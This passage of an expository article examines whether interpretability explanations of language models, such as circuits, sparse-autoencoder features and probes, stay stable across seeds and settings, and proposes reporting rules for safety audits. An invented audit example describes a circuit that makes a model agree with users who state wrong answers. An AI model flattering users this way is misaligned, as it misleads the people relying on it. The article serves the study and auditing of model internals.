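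Many recent studies trace circuits between features instead of between attention heads and layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a method in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the model's feedforward layers with a dictionary of features that can write to every later layer. The resulting attribution graph shows how the tokens of one prompt affect the active features, and how those features affect one another and the output. Error nodes represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

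No one seems to have run a test like that of Méloux and colleagues on these graphs. A graph usually explains a single prompt, so there is no dataset to resample. Repeating the analysis would instead mean rewording the prompt or training the transcoder with another seed. The usual quality scores measure how well one graph accounts for the model's output, and two quite different graphs could both score well. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building the graphs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

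Some studies test part of this question. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found an overlap of about 0.9 between graphs from neighbouring layers for the same prompt, but all the graphs came from one analysis of one model. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added a single word, ranging from "please" to strong insults, to questions for three small models. In the graphs, features sensitive to the added word gained influence and features central to the reasoning lost some. The models' answers also changed. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 24% to 16% with the most toxic words, so the graphs may have correctly recorded a change in the model's computation.

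The closest test is in Li (2026), *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Li trained pairs of TopK SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M with six different seeds, and measured how much of one seed's graph could be rebuilt from another's. Since the features differ between seeds, Li wrote each feature of one SAE as a combination of a few features of the other. This recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared weights, when the other seed's graph included all its features, but only 47% when it included just the active ones, as attribution graphs normally do.

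Most of the missing part belonged to features just below the cutoff. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. The two SAEs therefore contained much of the same information about how the layers are connected, but the cutoff excluded different parts of it in each.

The cutoff also causes errors when researchers use a graph to predict the effects of an intervention. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, switching off one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard graph assumes that this set stays the same. In one Pythia-70M pair, the graph's predictions of the next layer's feature activations were typically wrong by 74% of the true change. Applying the cutoff again to the predicted scores reduced this error to 12%.

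The corrected graph predicted the features better but the model's behaviour worse. Li put the predicted activations back into the model on the agreement task and compared the resulting change in output with the change from the real intervention. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the corrected one, which was worse than the 0.237 from assuming no change at all. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction jumps by more than the model's own activation does. In the real model, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed. Some of the features that appear or disappear in a graph may therefore reflect the SAE's cutoff more than any change in the model.

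## Does instability show that an explanation is wrong?

An unstable explanation is not necessarily wrong. It may be a noisy estimate of something real, or one of several explanations that fit the network equally well. It may also change because the model handles different inputs differently. Stability doesn't prove that an explanation is right either, since a biased method can return the same wrong answer every time.

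### Telling the causes apart

To help identify the cause of the instability, a researcher can repeat the analysis with much more data and test each explanation on the inputs that produced the others.

| Cause of the instability | With much more data of the same kind | When tested on each other's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The results converge | They perform similarly, perhaps poorly |
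| Several explanations fit equally well | The results keep changing | They all work about equally well |
| The model uses different mechanisms | The results converge for each kind of input, but differ between kinds | Each fails on the other kinds of input |

These causes can combine. For example, when two connections contribute equally, sampling noise determines which one enters the circuit. If one contributes slightly more, enough data would identify it, but choosing it over the other would make little difference.

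### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. (Three of them later ran the bootstrap tests of circuits described in the previous section.) They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for each of the two acceptable cases separately:

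| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical step. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.3, the neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, and with a cut-off of 0.7, it detects whether both are. Each neuron's interpretation also has to fit those of the neurons before and after it. Even so, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, which makes about 45,500 across all 85 circuits.

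The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In total, 159 ways of mapping an algorithm onto the network passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

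These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But preferring the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation. More data would not help either, since the search already covered every circuit and the network never changed.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

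### What further interventions can settle

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example in which a better test leaves only one explanation. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Researchers often test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking the output. In this network, A alone passes, and so does B alone. Forcing one component to 1 when the input is 0 separates the candidates:

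| Explanation | Input 1, other components set to 0 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the full network does | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. Choosing the smallest circuit would have been a mistake, and an engineer who disabled A to remove the behaviour would have seen no change. But in a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate circuits.

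The question of which components matter also has several answers in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that leads through Simba to the answer "Scar". Yavuz then replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a question whose answer was "Simba". This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

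Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. A researcher who had tried only one of these subsets could have reported it as the cause and missed the other.

### The same mechanism or a different one?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits do different things. In their main task, a model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to copy the next word. They divided the words into four groups by frequency in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the groups. In five Pythia models, they searched for a circuit three times per condition, using a method that goes through the connections one by one and removes those whose removal hardly changes the output.

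Circuits for rare and common words shared slightly fewer edges than repeated circuits for the same group, but the differences did not reflect different copying mechanisms. To test whether the model copies rare words differently, Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others, so the added edges were useful for copying in general.

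This conclusion is convincing only if the test can detect different mechanisms when they exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers in which the first token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Separate interventions confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for copying and feedforward layers for the memorized table. The last column of the table below shows the accuracy gain on other conditions as a share of the gain on the edges' own condition.

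| Models | Overlap of circuits, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, word frequency | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M, word frequency | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-1.4B, word frequency | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Small transformers with two mechanisms | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

When Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on each other's data, accuracy changed by less than 2%, even though the circuits' overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was only 0.39. In a similar test on subject-verb agreement, most of the gain also transferred.

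A circuit can have a stable core even when its list of edges varies between conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that appeared in all five conditions gave only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Including every edge that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in all but the smallest model. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition is too strict if the model has interchangeable routes, because each search may keep a different one.

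The results in Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) are less reassuring. Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using thousands of combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that dominated it. Pairs of these combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

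Much of this disagreement arose because the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 edges. The common statement about early layers described large circuits, and the one about late layers described small circuits, so the two may describe different parts of one ranking. Among circuits of equal size, statements about the layers alone still differed 27% of the time.

Mahale also argues that the circuits are not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, and their accuracies alone would produce about 59.7%. But a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right on about 51% of prompts, roughly the rate expected from guessing between the two names. Because some circuits did not work, part of this result concerns failed explanations rather than rival ones. Circuits of the most accurate sizes were right on 95% of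 prompts and agreed on 92%, although their mistakes fell on different prompts.

Sometimes a change in the circuit reveals something about the model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored the importance of every edge in Gemma-2-2B for 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. The rankings fell into about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%.

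This pattern suggests different mechanisms because the change in ranking follows a meaningful difference between the inputs and coincides with a change in behaviour. The agreement circuits that depended on the prompt template may also reflect different mechanisms. But Sun did not test each circuit on the other kinds of problem, and the groups merged into one at a lower similarity threshold. The model probably uses many of the same components for all the kinds of problem.

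### Do findings carry over to a retrained model?

An explanation can be correct for one model and fail for another that differs only in its training seed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 26 designs of small GPT-type models with 2 to 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. The team trained 50 copies of each design with up to 8 layers and 5 of each 12-layer design.

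An attention head produces a table of how much each token draws on each earlier token. Bali and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare these tables on 100 prompts. For each head in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy and averaged the similarities. In one 8-layer design, the average was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were usually the least stable, and their drop in similarity was larger in deeper models.

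The figure of 0.70 is hard to interpret because unrelated heads do not score zero. The table entries are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is the same for every head. Together, these facts guarantee a cosine of at least 0.2 on a 5-token prompt but only 0.02 on a 50-token prompt. This difference may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found lower stability on longer prompts. Choosing the best match among several heads also raises the score.

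Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a retrained model will lack only the minor parts of a circuit.

Training with AdamW, an optimizer that steadily shrinks the weights, made the attention heads more stable in the deeper models and barely affected the models' text prediction. The residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, was more stable than the heads with or without AdamW, but the researchers measured it with a score that ignores rotations, a more forgiving comparison.

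Ignoring rotations makes sense if two models represent the same information along different axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that models trained with different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, so their explanations differ only in how they describe those features. A good match after rotation supports this only if it also holds for data that the researcher did not use to find the rotation. In Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions, a rotation (with a reflection if necessary) can align any 512 perpendicular directions with any other 512 perpendicular directions, whether or not the models learned the same features.

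Large-scale patterns may also be reproducible when individual heads are not. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four models with different seeds and found that their overall organization was very similar, with a distinct group of spacing tokens in each. It also found smaller differences that it could not explain.

### When a non-unique explanation is good enough

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world with different basic quantities but make the same predictions. In Yavuz's experiment, someone who only wanted to change the model's answer could use any of the subsets that worked.

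The same argument arose in a dispute over Distributed Alignment Search. Critics warned that changing an activation along the direction the method finds can switch on a normally dormant pathway, which would misrepresent how the model works. Defenders replied that the method still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Both can be right, because researchers may be able to manipulate behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

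This defence covers fewer of the claims that matter in a safety audit. Finding a second circuit doesn't contradict an auditor's claim that one circuit can produce a dangerous behaviour, but it could disprove a claim that disabling that circuit makes the model safe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that researchers who believe a network implements one true algorithm have even more reason to care about uniqueness, because they need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

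### How a stable result can be wrong

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover how a model really reasons. Robustness rules out some bad explanations, but a method that ignored the model and always returned the same picture would be perfectly stable. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and repeating an analysis measures only the variance.

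Regularization can cause this kind of error. In the first section's example, ridge removed nearly all of the difference between two weights, whether or not that difference was real. A probe can also be accurate and reproducible yet find a direction the network does not use.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) ran its method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms twice, with different seeds, and got nearly the same result for two prompts. This is evidence that the method gives consistent results for those prompts, but both runs would share any bias in the method's objective.

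Yavuz found a clear example of a stable but misleading result, which might suggest that 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model store facts about capital cities. The model answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions the reduction was 24%, and the same neuron had the largest effect every time.

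But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the model's preference changed by about 1% or less. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around values of about 2.5. Zeroing the neurons removed a constant signal that the model relied on, and there was no evidence that this signal carried facts about particular cities. Zeroing them had given the same misleading impression on every question.

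### The dead salmon and random controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running so many tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment and reviews evidence that many interpretability methods also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

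The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error, and the researcher can ask how precisely the data determine it. If several explanations tie, the researcher should report all of them.

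The researcher should also run the same analysis on random networks. If a probe on the trained model beats the probes on all of 100 random copies, the chance of such a result under the random alternative is at most 1 in 101. The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment of film reviews in BERT.** Probes on every layer of this older language model beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies.
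- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** The random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. After passing through random layers, the figure was still about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than that.

A probe can be accurate on a random network because the network still gives each word its own vector, from which the probe can learn that "terrible" usually appears in negative reviews. The control therefore shows that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that training created a representation of sentiment, but it doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

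The right control depends on the claim. Yavuz's neurons passed a comparison with random neurons, and the problem appeared only in a test that used values from other questions. A random control also cannot distinguish between explanations that all fit the trained model, such as the 85 XOR circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such controls a low bar and recommends more varied interventions when several pathways can produce the same behaviour.

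## What should an audit require researchers to report?

For any interpretability claim, an audit should require researchers to report evidence that the explanation works and a measure of how much it changes when they vary the choices used to produce it. Both are needed because a stable explanation can be wrong, and an explanation that works may be one of many. Researchers have proposed specific rules for several methods, but the thresholds are tentative and the field has no agreed standard.

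### The framework of Yu and Kumbier

Statisticians had already worked on this problem for data analysis in general. *Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) proposes a framework with three principles. Predictability means checking a model against data that were not used to fit it. Computability means that the available computers can carry out the analysis and its checks. Stability means that another researcher who made different but equally reasonable choices would reach a similar conclusion.

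To test stability, the researcher names a target, such as the set of edges in a circuit, then chooses what to change and how to measure the effect. The changes should include resampling and varying human decisions, such as how to clean the data or which algorithm to use. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024) notes that in earlier biomedical studies, varying such decisions could alter the results about as much as a bootstrap did. A bootstrap alone may therefore miss a large part of the variation.

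Yu and Kumbier first discard models that predict poorly, then measure how much the remaining models agree. The same order makes sense for circuits. Some of the unstable Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of prompts, so an auditor could have rejected them without measuring their overlap.

The framework has no fixed list of changes to test. Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice is subjective and ask researchers to justify it in a notebook that contains the code and covers every step from the original question to the interpretation.

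### Rules that researchers have proposed

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Researchers would report how much the circuits' error varies and the average Jaccard index between the circuits. This would show whether a circuit depends on which examples happened to be in the dataset. One hundred repetitions give reasonable but limited precision, because an edge that appears in all 100 circuits could still be absent from up to about 3% of such circuits in the long run.

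Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to vary the search settings and the strength of the intervention. Varying the settings would reveal cases like the one in which two reasonable settings gave circuits with almost no overlap, and varying the strength would show whether a circuit appears only when the intervention is strong.

For probes that monitor a model, Khatri recommends counting how many verdicts change, because most of the changes caused by rounding did not show up in accuracy. Evaluators should also separate rounding errors from changes in the generated text, and state the serving configuration, such as the batch size and number format. If a probe reads generated text, the operator can use software that keeps the order of addition fixed, or run the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe. Otherwise, the operator should measure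 how often verdicts change. Khatri's verdicts stayed the same across batch sizes in float32, which makes that format attractive for audits, but an audit should also test bfloat16 if the deployed monitor uses it.

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing a regression probe's penalty by the effect of interventions, which would catch an accurate probe whose direction the network does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, the 95% is weak evidence that the activations encode the property. The survey accepts probes as a way to audit a model for sensitive information but lists judging a model's safety from probing results as an inappropriate use.

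The scores that researchers use to judge explanations of SAE features also vary. Typically, one language model writes an explanation of a feature and another scores how well it predicts the feature's activity. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this scoring by varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording. For one common score on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but for three of the four scores tested, the ten best features from different draws overlapped about as little as they would by chance.

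The proposed audit would therefore repeat the evaluation with several random draws and calculate the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. Scores with a correlation below 0.5 would count as unreliable. The lists of best features would also need a Jaccard index at least twice what chance would give. This second threshold is very lenient. With 250 features and lists of ten, two random lists share 0.4 features on average, so lists that share fewer than one feature on average could still pass.

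*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes a checklist that requires error bars or similar measures "with a clear explanation of what variability they capture". Bootstrap error bars capture variability from the choice of examples, not from the seed or the baseline. The checklist also requires effects to be clearly larger than the normal variability, and conclusions to match the results recorded when the code ran.

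### What a Jaccard index of 0.8 means

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8. Two circuits of 20 edges each meet it if they share 18 edges (18 of 22 distinct edges, or 0.82), but not if they share only 17 (17 of 23, or 0.74). In general, circuits of equal size must share more than eight ninths of their edges.

The threshold is harder to meet for small circuits. Two circuits of five edges pass only if they are identical, because replacing one edge reduces the index to 4/6, or 0.67. Two circuits of 100 edges can differ in 11 edges and still pass.

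Very large circuits can pass by chance. If a search kept a random 90% of a network's components each time, two such selections would have an index of about 0.82. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) explains the usual remedy, a correction that makes the expected score of a random selection independent of its size. One such measure is the consistency index, which *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) reports alongside the Jaccard index. For two circuits of k edges that share r edges, out of d possible edges, it is

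(rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

The chance-corrected score is 1 for identical circuits and 0 when they overlap only as much as chance would predict. The random selections of 90% would therefore score about 0. Two 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small that share 18 edges would score 0.90. The formula assumes circuits of equal size, but repeated searches often give circuits of different sizes. *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) lists five properties of a good stability measure, including the ability to handle any collection of sets.

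Dividing the index by its chance value, as van der Ben and colleagues do, would not work well for circuits. GPT-2 small has so many edges that two 20-edge circuits sharing a single edge would have an index about 80 times the chance value.

The index counts all edges equally, a weakness that Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Two 20-edge circuits therefore fail if they differ only in three unimportant edges, while two circuits that share 19 edges pass with an index of 0.90, even if the remaining edge carries half the effect. Weighting the edges by their scores would correct both results if the scores are reliable.

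An average over pairs can also hide a second circuit. If 90 of 100 bootstrap datasets give one circuit and the other 10 all give another that shares no edges with it, the average index is still 0.82. Méloux and colleagues found that the indices for GPT-2 small sometimes formed several clusters, which could mean that there are several competing circuits or that a few edges lie near the cutoff. An auditor should therefore ask for the full distribution and for how often each edge appears, and treat a value below 0.8 as a reason to investigate rather than an automatic failure.

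### What to report for each method

The table lists tests for the main methods. A dagger (†) marks an inference from the experiments on that method. The other entries come from the sources in the last column.

| Method | What to vary | What to report | What to disclose | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Penalty; batch size and number format; training examples† | Effect of interventions at each penalty; share of verdicts that change; cosine similarity of refitted directions† | Serving configuration; penalty and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix† | Emneby and colleagues; Khatri |
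| Influence function | Damping, halved and doubled†; number of solver steps† | Overlap of the top-ranked training examples† | How the researcher chose the damping; eigenvalues of the inverted matrix† | Wang and colleagues |
| Attribution | Baseline†; seed and background examples† | Range of each input part's score | Baseline and number of samples or steps†; difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output† | Yu and Kumbier |
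| SAE | Seed | Average similarity of matched features, by how often they are active; share of runs that contain the named feature† | Dictionary size and number of active features†; whether the runs shared their starting weights† | Song and colleagues |
| Circuit | Dataset, by bootstrap; search settings; intervention strength | Average Jaccard index; variation in circuit error; share of circuits that contain each edge | Search settings; scores just above and below the cutoff† | Méloux and colleagues; Yu and Kumbier |

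Two of these entries extend examples from Yu and Kumbier, who suggest reporting the range of each pixel's score across different network designs and how often a statistical model selects each variable. An audit can similarly report the range of each pixel's score across different baselines and how often a search selects each edge.

All the eigenvalues are worth reporting because the condition number depends only on the largest and smallest. With the full list and the penalty, an auditor can calculate how much ridge or damping shrinks the solution along each direction. If the penalty suppresses nearly all directions, the result may be stable mostly because of the penalty.

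Every test also needs a comparison with the ordinary variation between seeds, which researchers can measure by repeating the analysis with new seeds and nothing else changed. Khatri trained each probe with only one seed, so it is unclear whether rounding changes a probe's accuracy by less than retraining would.

### An invented stability report

In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that a circuit of 20 edges makes a language model agree with users who state a wrong answer, and that disabling the circuit stops this behaviour. The developer has 500 pairs of prompts from five templates, uses 300 to search for the circuit, and reserves the other 200 (40 per template) for a final test.

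| Invented test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| 100 bootstrap datasets | Average Jaccard index of 0.74; 14 edges appear in every circuit, and 12 others appear in half of them on average |
| Seven search settings | Index of 0.60 to 0.82 with the original circuit; the same 14 edges appear every time |
| Three intervention strengths | All 14 edges appear at the two higher strengths, and 11 of them at the lowest |
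| bfloat16 compared with float32 | The model's answer changes on 3 of the 200 reserved prompts |
| Disabling the 14 edges | Agreement with wrong answers falls from 62% to 20% on the reserved prompts |
| Disabling 14 random edges | Agreement falls from 62% to 61% |
| Results by template, with the 14 edges disabled | Agreement of 10% on four templates and 60% on the fifth |

The 20-edge circuit misses the 0.8 threshold because only 14 of its edges are stable. The other six change each time. The developer could reasonably narrow the claim to the 14 stable edges, but would be doing so after seeing the results. Yu and Kumbier warn that testing a revised claim on the same data can produce false findings, and suggest using held-out data instead. The reserved prompts are meant for this test.

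On those prompts, the 14 edges clearly matter for four of the five templates. But with these edges disabled, the model still agrees with wrong answers on 40 of the 200 prompts, 24 of them from the fifth template. The evidence supports the claim that the edges contribute to the behaviour on most templates, but disabling them does not stop it. The Jaccard index did not reveal this problem because every bootstrap dataset mixed all five templates.

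### Reporting only the most stable setting

A stability requirement gives researchers a reason to try many settings and publish the best one. Suppose ten settings each have a true average index of 0.77, and sampling noise gives each estimate a standard deviation of 0.03. A single estimate would exceed 0.8 about 16% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of the ten would exceed it about 82% of the time.

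Researchers can also make an explanation more stable but less informative, for example by using a very strong penalty, a tiny SAE dictionary or the same starting weights in every run. An audit should therefore require researchers to report every setting they tried, including those that failed, and the results of the final setting on new data. It is also safer to fix the accuracy threshold for the screening step that Yu and Kumbier recommend before seeing the circuits, because a researcher who sets it afterward could use it to remove the circuits that disagree.

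Sometimes a result appears under only one setting for a good reason, such as that the setting gives a more accurate approximation. Méloux and colleagues allow such results but say that researchers must disclose the dependence on the setting.

### Cost and access

The tests that need the least compute reuse calculations the researcher has already made. For example, a bootstrap can recombine each example's saved edge scores. For GPT-2 small, the scores of all 32,491 edges on 1,000 examples take about 130 megabytes in float32. A linear probe is also quick to refit. Testing another gradient approximation or intervention strength usually requires new runs of the model, so trying seven could take about seven times as long as one search.

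Anything that involves retraining costs much more, including each additional seed for an SAE and any direct check of influence scores.

*PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025), an update of Yu and Kumbier's framework, recommends running stability checks as often as resources allow and documenting each one. In an audit, the number of checks should depend on the importance of the claim. One SAE may be enough to suggest ideas for further tests. If a safety case relies on a particular feature, training the SAE with five more seeds would be informative, because a feature that reappears only half the time has about a 3% chance of appearing in all five.

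Closed models make these checks harder because outside auditors may have no access to the weights or activations. A developer could still give auditors the circuit from each bootstrap dataset, the scores for each example and the eigenvalues. They could then recalculate the overlap and look for edges near the cutoff, but they could not confirm that the developer had calculated the scores correctly.

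Auditors would learn more if they could choose some of the tests. For example, they could supply prompts that the developer has not seen, select the seeds at random, and watch the developer run the agreed code. The developer should also state whether the audited model uses the same number format and software as the public service.

### Official requirements

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues write that the field "has yet to establish a standardized system to audit experiments". They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly correct, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

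Their statement is about researchers' shared practice. A particular regulator, standards body or laboratory may still ask for some of these tests, so an auditor has to check the rules that apply to the system. Méloux and colleagues mention new legal frameworks that mandate explainability, but a duty to provide an explanation does not by itself require evidence that the explanation would still hold with another seed or baseline. The thresholds of 0.8 for circuits and 0.5 for SAE scores are researchers' proposals and have no official force of their own.

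Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop guidelines on a public platform, where anyone could post failed replications and other evidence for or against a guideline. One precedent they cite is a biology standard that lists the minimum information researchers must report about experiments measuring gene activity. They recommend keeping the requirements minimal and open to revision, partly because passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is.
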